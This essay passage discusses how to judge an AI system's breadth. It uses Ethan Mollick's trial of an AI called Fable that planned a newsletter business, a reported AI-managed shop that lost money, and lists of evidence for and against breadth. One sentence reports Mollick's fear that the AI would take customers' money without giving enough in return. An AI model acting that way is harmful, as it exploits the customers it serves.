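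The most informative case for breadth is one that Mollick stopped early. He told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to prepare the first issues. Mollick, who assesses business plans for a living, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this by the end of a semester. But he didn't let Fable run the business, partly because he was afraid it would take customers' money without giving them enough in return.

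So he has good evidence that Fable can plan a business and none that it can run one. A system can have the first ability without the second. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco, managed by an AI, that fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months. New shops with human managers often lose money too, and a different AI might have done better, but reading a business plan would not have revealed the problem with the rent.

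Mollick's trials are more varied than most benchmarks and much closer to real work, but he chose the tasks and judged the results himself. Others may find the trials hard to repeat. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes at a time.

### What would count for and against breadth

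Some impressive or disappointing results are nearly irrelevant to breadth. A new record in mathematics shows more depth in an ability the system already had. Failing to make a great scientific discovery is little evidence that a system lacks breadth, because almost no people make one either.

These findings would count in favour of breadth:

- On private tests of all ten faculties, the system's weakest result is no worse than a typical adult's weakest result.
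- The same version, with the same harness, achieves all of its results.
- It does about as well when examiners introduce kinds of task that nobody has published or used for training.
- It succeeds at everyday tasks as consistently as people do.
- Its scores correctly predict how well it will do in jobs that were not part of the tests.

These would count against it:

- It does much worse on new questions than on published ones of the same difficulty.
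- Even after instruction and practice, it can't do something that nearly every adult can do, and the reason isn't just that it lacks a sense or a limb.
- It needs people to build a new harness for each new kind of task.
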